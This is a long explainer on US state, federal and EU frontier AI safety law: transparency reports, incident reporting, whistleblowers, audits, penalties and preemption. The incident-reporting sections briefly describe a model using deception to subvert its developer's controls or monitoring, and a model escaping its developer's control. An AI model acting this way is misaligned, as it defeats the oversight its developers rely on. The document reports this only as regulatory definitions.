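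Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took to follow the framework. They can include this in a system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

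California's law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a new model in-house without publishing a transparency report. A large developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from the state's public records law.

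The duty is still unusual because it gives a government some information about models the public may not know exist. Its value depends heavily on the developer, which decides how to assess the risk and what to put in the summary. The statute gives the office no power to demand the full assessment or stop the internal use.

### Critical safety incidents

Developers must report four kinds of event. The first is unauthorized access to, or modification or removal of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

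Only the fourth category covers a warning sign before anyone has been hurt. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights but nobody had yet been injured, the theft would not fit the first category. A model that escaped its developer's control and damaged computers but injured nobody would not qualify either, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion or the escape involved deception that met the fourth category's test. Authorities would often want to know about such events while they could still prevent injuries.

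A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

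Trade groups objected that a company might not know all the facts after 15 days. The statute allows developers to amend a report when they learn more, which partly addresses this objection. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying details. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so even then Californians may learn that an incident happened but not which company's model was involved.

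### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or punish them for doing so. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law's transparency provisions or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

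An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the protected report was a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. Courts can award attorney's fees and issue temporary orders to protect the employee. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

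Trade groups argued that California's existing whistleblower laws were enough and that one industry should not have special rules. The existing laws still apply, and they protect other employees who report violations of SB 53. The new protection matters most when a safety researcher believes a model is dangerous but cannot identify any law the company has broken.

### The million-dollar ceiling

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can seek it. A large developer can face the penalty for breaking its own framework, failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement or failing to report an incident.

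A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The total could grow if a court found many violations, but the statute has no rule for counting them. Its penalty section also does not mention orders to stop a release, which SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

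Industry groups said that even a $1 million fine was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The legislature did not add a correction period, but because penalties vary with severity, courts can treat a late document more leniently than a broken safety commitment.

### What the legislature cut from SB 53

Amendments to SB 53 in July 2025 added an annual third-party audit from 2030, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor would have checked whether a developer was complying with its own safety protocol. The 2030 start date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. By September, the bill no longer included the audit requirement.

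This was the most important cut because it removed the main way to check whether companies keep their promises. Without it, the attorney general relies largely on what developers publish and report and what employees disclose. No outside body has a routine right to inspect a developer's records. The California Report's principle was "trust but verify", but the final law does much less for verification than for disclosure.

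The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the law's whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the protections would therefore exclude outside red-teamers and auditors. SB 1047 had covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

Other changes received less attention:

- The July text made any unauthorized access to model weights a reportable incident, whether or not it hurt anyone.
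- Developers would have had to publish their assessments of internal-use risks. They now send confidential summaries to the state.
- If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain publicly why it was releasing the model anyway.
- Transparency reports would have described how much access outside evaluators had before release, whether the evaluators were independent, and what limits the company placed on them.
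- The attorney general could have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation, without waiting for the legislature.

At least one change made the bill stricter. In July, a catastrophic risk had to threaten more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that number to 50. But most of the changes favoured developers, and the committee presented them as a response to the bill's opponents. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed the bill in September, and several other groups opposed it unless the legislature made more changes.

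### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original version required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, give them to the authorities and review them every year. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

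New York's definition of a safety incident was much wider than California's. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists theft or escape of model weights, unauthorized use of a model, critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request. A developer had to report any such incident that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

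Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. New York governors often make such deals. The governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders then introduce a second bill, called a chapter amendment, with the agreed changes. No formal rule requires the legislature to honor the deal, but MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) observed that no legislature had broken one, and that Hochul had used them to change about one in seven of the bills sent to her.

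Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the entire original article with text modelled on SB 53, so accounts of the act from 2025 do not reliably describe the law that takes effect in January 2027.

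The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended text, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It also uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of critical safety incident. The theft of a model is therefore no longer reportable in New York unless it leads to injury or fits another category.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical. Both requirements cover the same ten subjects, but their wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording could give the state firmer grounds for rejecting a vague framework, although no court has yet decided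 the question.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. New York's deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot extend it by prolonging its investigation. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require a report within 24 hours.

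New York also creates a specialized regulator. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, will receive incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks. The office reports to the department's superintendent. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas a California developer can choose its own reasonable schedule. From January 2028, the office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law.

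Large frontier developers must register by filing disclosure statements with the office and pay assessments towards its running costs, according to BillTrack50. The office can see from the filings which companies consider themselves covered, and the assessments give it its own income. The department has broad powers to make rules and enforce the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also stresses the rulemaking power and calls some of the act's provisions a marked departure from California's law. The office could use that power to make general duties more precise without waiting for the legislature, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services can do so only within narrow limits.

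New York's penalties are closer to California's. BillTrack50 lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. The amended act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York must rely on other laws for protection.

SB 1047 is a useful benchmark for the two later laws, since it shows which powers California's legislature was once willing to grant.

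| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the fullest duties | Same as SB 53 |
| Limit on acceptable risk | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None; the company writes its own framework and must follow it | Same as SB 53 |
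| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for the most serious violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

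### Illinois and independent audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, two years earlier than the audit requirement that California dropped from SB 53 would have. Audits address the weakest point of a law that lets companies write their own rules. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company skipped a promised test, which an attorney general who sees only the company's published account may never learn.

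SB 1047's auditors would have judged whether developers complied with statutory duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. The audits once planned for SB 53 would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol. Such an audit can show that a developer broke its commitments, but a developer with an undemanding protocol could pass easily.

Auditors also need to be competent and independent of the companies that pay them. Two other California bills in 2025 dealt with oversight of these outside reviewers. AB 1405 proposed a state register for AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organizations to certify developers' safety practices, and offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to seek certification, but also to prefer the certifier with the weakest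 requirements.

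## Can the federal government override the state laws?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, but as of December 2026 it has not displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. A president cannot override them by executive order alone. The Trump administration has instead used lawsuits, funding threats and direct lobbying to discourage states from regulating AI. The leading bill in the House would replace much of the three state laws with federal duties, though one of its two authors now wants stricter state laws to remain in force.

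### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a federal law can displace a state one, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by writing into a statute which ones it displaces. Courts can also find that a federal statute implicitly preempts a state law because the two conflict, for example when nobody could obey both. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only with powers that Congress has given them.

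An executive order can direct federal officials to sue a state or withhold money from it, but it cannot repeal the state's laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote in December 2025 that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler opposes the administration's policy, but the text of Trump's order is consistent with his view. It does not declare any state law void, and it asks officials to draft legislation that would preempt state laws.

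Congress had considered express preemption earlier that year, when a budget bill in the Senate contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The RAISE Act had just passed New York's legislature, and SB 53 was still moving through California's. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without adding federal safety duties to replace them. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

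### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) complains of "50 different regulatory regimes", of laws that put ideological bias into models, and of states regulating beyond their borders. It gives federal agencies several tasks:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.
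- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech.
- Commerce also had to make states with onerous laws ineligible for some money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed. The threat covers "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks.
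- Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting law could still qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal consumer protection law preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

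The First Amendment argument is most relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require developers to disclose information. The funding conditions differ from preemption because the state's law remains valid, and its legislators decide whether to keep it and lose the money.

The order did not stop states from legislating. New York completed its amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 later in the year. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

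### Pressure on Utah and Colorado

In Utah, the administration intervened before a bill became law. HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, closely resembled SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It would also have required a child protection plan from any large developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users and could foreseeably reach minors.

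On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The letter had no legal force, but it came from a Republican White House to the leader of a Republican majority. Fiefia still unseated a sitting state senator in a June primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

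Executive Order 14365 singled out one state law for criticism, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The act dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", the unfair treatment of protected groups by AI systems, rather than frontier safety. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. Twenty days later, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement focused on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

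Colorado changed its law before any court had ruled, so the administration got a weaker law but no precedent to use against California or New York. The suits probably added to the pressure on Colorado's legislature, though the timing alone does not show that they caused the rewrite.

### The FTC's theory

On 1 July 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The FTC (2026) argues that a company may break the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices if it distorts a model's outputs to serve an undisclosed ideological aim. It says the Act impliedly preempts a state law that requires such distortion, to the extent that the two conflict.

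Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, so the commission's argument depends on a conflict between the Act and the state's law. That conflict is hard to find, because the commission objects to distortions that a company keeps secret. A company could apparently obey both laws by following the state's and telling its customers that it does so. A policy statement also only explains how an agency interprets the law, and a court could reject that interpretation.

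Opponents filed comments before the 31 July deadline. EPIC (2026) denied that complying with a consumer protection law is deceptive. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the statement would itself violate the First Amendment by letting the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some supporters of preemption also had concerns about free speech or doubts about whether the proposal would work.

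Even if courts accepted the theory, it would have little effect on SB 53 and similar laws, which do not regulate the content of models' answers. By late November the statement was still a proposal, and neither it nor the task force had led to a court ruling on preemption.

### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a statute that would combine preemption with federal safety duties. Their first version, the Great American AI Act, was a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", although the draft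 did not distinguish this from preemption.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court against other state measures. Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed their proposal and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office says the change won the support of Public Knowledge, a group that had objected to the draft.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duties. Each level includes the duties of the one before it.

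| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
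| Very large frontier | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in that period | Hire a licensed verification organization for ongoing assessments |

On paper, these duties are stricter than California's. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue.

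The annual audit would check whether a developer follows its own framework, while the licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This is a real safety standard, but it is very hard to apply because a verifier might have to weigh likely medical advances against a small and uncertain chance of mass deaths.

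The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90, with renewals if the secretary made new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground. Commerce could still give a different reason for a restriction, so the bill would not clearly rule out another export order like the one the department sent Anthropic in June.

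### What section 9(b) would bar

In return for these duties, section 9(b) would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws that states have already passed.

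States could still protect minors, regulate people and businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas.

The preemption clause has no delayed start and no expiry date. Large developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a federal framework, so California could lose its framework requirement before a federal one applied. The verification duty would begin even later, at least a year after Commerce licensed the first organization able to do the work. One of the bill's supporters, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

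On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a different approach, which she called "floor preemption". Federal law would displace only weaker state rules, and states could keep or adopt more protective ones. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

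If federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal rule is more protective. New York and the FRONTIER Act both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but New York defines an incident more narrowly. New York's maximum penalty for repeat violations is higher, at $3 million, although the federal penalty could grow every day. A court might reach a different answer if it compared the laws as a whole rather than provision by provision.

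### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the company based the bill on a policy framework it published in June, which covered developers of very large models if they had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's test would cover a company that spent billions on training but had nothing to sell, while the FRONTIER Act's higher levels would not, because they require both revenue and spending.

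Both bills would require safety plans, public reports on new models, outside evaluation and incident reports to the Commerce Department. Anthropic's draft would also protect whistleblowers. It would override some state laws in roughly the same three areas as section 9(b).

The bills differ most on who could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order, and the developer could generally challenge it in court only after it became final. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model, and other agencies could not suspend one at all. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement, since Commerce's June order had forced it to take two models offline. Requiring a judge's approval would make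 arbitrary orders less likely, but it would take time that officials might not have in an emergency.

### The cost of different rules and the risk of removing them

Supporters of preemption argue that a company operating nationwide should not have to follow different AI rules in each state. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, says that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs. The group's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

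This estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it is weak evidence about frontier safety laws. Only a few state laws concern frontier models, and they place most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York also rewrote its law to resemble California's. Where the two still differ, a developer can usually comply with both by following the stricter rule, such as the shorter deadline for reporting an incident. The cost argument would be stronger if many states passed frontier laws that required incompatible tests or audits.

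Opponents fear that preemption would remove the main binding rules that American frontier developers face and stop states from responding to new dangers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said that the June draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Fiefia objected to the draft's three-year freeze, which he called "a lifetime in AI". He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

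Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed judging any national standard by whether it protects at least as much as it preempts, which is a useful test. The 2025 moratorium would have failed because it offered no protection. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would do much better if officials wrote strong requirements and enforced them. But it relies on the Commerce Department to do both, lets the department raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, and could leave a gap before the federal duties begin. A federal minimum that states could exceed would reduce these risks, but the rules would be less uniform than industry wants.

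### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will expire and Trahan would have to reintroduce her new version.

That version would still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" standard that forbids conflicting state laws, whereas Trahan's floor would protect the strictest ones.

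At a panel on 1 December, Butler said he did not expect a comprehensive AI bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one either. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive. States may move sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the elections, and Fiefia, who will enter Utah's Senate, plans to revive the bill that the White House opposed.

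## What does the EU AI Act require of the most capable models?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by fining a developer, demanding access to its models or having a model taken off the market. The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, including those based in the United States and China.

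Unlike California's SB 53, the Act requires a developer to reduce serious risks regardless of its own safety policy. It does not specify how much testing or protection is enough, but a voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of that detail.

### Two tiers of general-purpose model

The Act places its duties on a model's "provider", roughly the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

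Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has duties on documentation and copyright. The safety duties apply only to the upper tier, which is models with systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk, which appears alongside the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*, covers risks that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. The risks must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission gives the example of a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission estimated that a handful of companies were developing models in this tier.

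A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can judge this with benchmarks and other technical tools, but Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

Before the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it must consider the criteria in *Annex 13* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computation used, benchmark results, and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a wide reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. A model that matches the leading models through better algorithms can therefore still enter the tier, but only after the Commission notices it.

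### How a provider notifies the Commission or contests the presumption

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Developers will often know before training ends, so the Commission can learn about a model months before the public does.

With its notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company might train a model so inefficiently that it uses more than 10^25 operations but performs far worse than the leading models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the argument must concern the model's capabilities. The provider has to prove its case. If the evidence is insufficient, the Commission must reject the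 argument, and the model stays in the upper tier.

A provider whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision if it offers reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

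Many companies adapt models that someone else built. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission explains that these companies become providers only in exceptional cases. Under the guidelines, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. If the original model had systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation its training took, the cutoff is instead a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

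Ordinary fine-tuning usually falls far short of this threshold. A company that crosses it has duties only for its own changes. For example, it might add a description of its new training data to the original developer's documentation.

This rule spares thousands of small businesses from duties they could not realistically perform. It also means that someone who cheaply strips the safeguards from a downloadable model and republishes it will usually not become a provider. The original developer remains responsible for anticipating that misuse and must assess the risks of the model's use as well as its release.

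### The duties of every provider

*Article 53* sets four duties for providers in both tiers:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
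- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the office can contact.

The documentation duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, architecture and usage information. Models with systemic risk do not get this exemption, and their developers must meet the Act's safety duties even if the models are free to download.

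### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model using standardized protocols and tools that "reflect the state of the art", including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development. It must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

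One of the Act's recitals, the non-binding explanations that precede its articles, states that providers should carry out the necessary evaluations before they first place a model on the market. The recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, allows either internal testing or independent external testing, so the Act itself does not require an outside evaluator.

The duty to mitigate is the most demanding of the four and the least precise. Suppose a developer follows its own policy, which requires no protection against misuse for cyberattacks. It would probably not have breached any duty under California's SB 53, but in the EU it could still have failed to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission would have to show that the developer's safeguards were inadequate, however, and terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" are open to dispute.

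### How a voluntary code fits onto binding duties

To address this problem, the Act directs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that spell out the duties. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, of which only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. The Commission confirmed its approval on 1 August, after it and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, had assessed the Code, according to Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025).

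A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonized standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonized standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start by assuming that it has complied. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that codes of practice do not grant this presumption and describes them as having "limited legal effect".

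A provider that does not sign the Code still has every duty in Articles 53 and 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. The Commission also warns that the provider may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

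A company may refuse to sign the Code and use a different method of testing, but the regulator will still judge that method with the Code as its main reference. Signing also has some benefits. The Commission said that in the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. It must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

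### The safety framework under the Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks that a particular model might pose.

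Each signatory must first write a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, mainly in terms of measurable capabilities, and explains which safeguards the signatory will apply when a model reaches each tier. The signatory must also estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. It has to finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The signatory must reassess the framework at least once a year.

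A signatory must then decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. It promises to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they are. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. SB 53 contains no such rule. But the signatory sets the risk tiers and judges whether a model has reached them, so a lenient company could set the tiers to suit itself. The AI Office can challenge that choice, because the underlying duty to mitigate comes from the Act.

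### The report on each model

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report before they place a model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The report describes the model, how the company assessed and mitigated the model's risks, and why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also includes evaluation results and describes any outside testing.

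A company may release the model as soon as it has submitted the report, without waiting for the AI Office to reply or give permission. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. The office could therefore still be reading the report after millions of people have started using the model.

A company must update the report when it has reason to believe the report's conclusions no longer hold, for instance because users have found a way around the safeguards. For its most capable models, it must generally provide an update at least every six months.

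The Code gives the regulator detailed documents that the public may never see. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to reduce risks. California, by contrast, relies mainly on publication.

### External evaluation

The Code is stricter than the Act on outside testing. In addition to testing by its own staff, a signatory must have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, with two exceptions.

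A company can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model that has already been through a full assessment. This exception suits a company that releases a smaller version of an existing model. The company makes the comparison itself but must be able to justify it.

The other exception applies if the signatory looks for suitable evaluators and cannot find any. The Code's example of a reasonable search is an open call lasting 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The exception is understandable in a young field with few qualified evaluators, but it weakens the requirement in specialized areas such as biological weapons, where outside testing would be most valuable.

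After release, signatories must also give some independent researchers free access to the model so that they can look for risks the company missed.

### Models used inside the company

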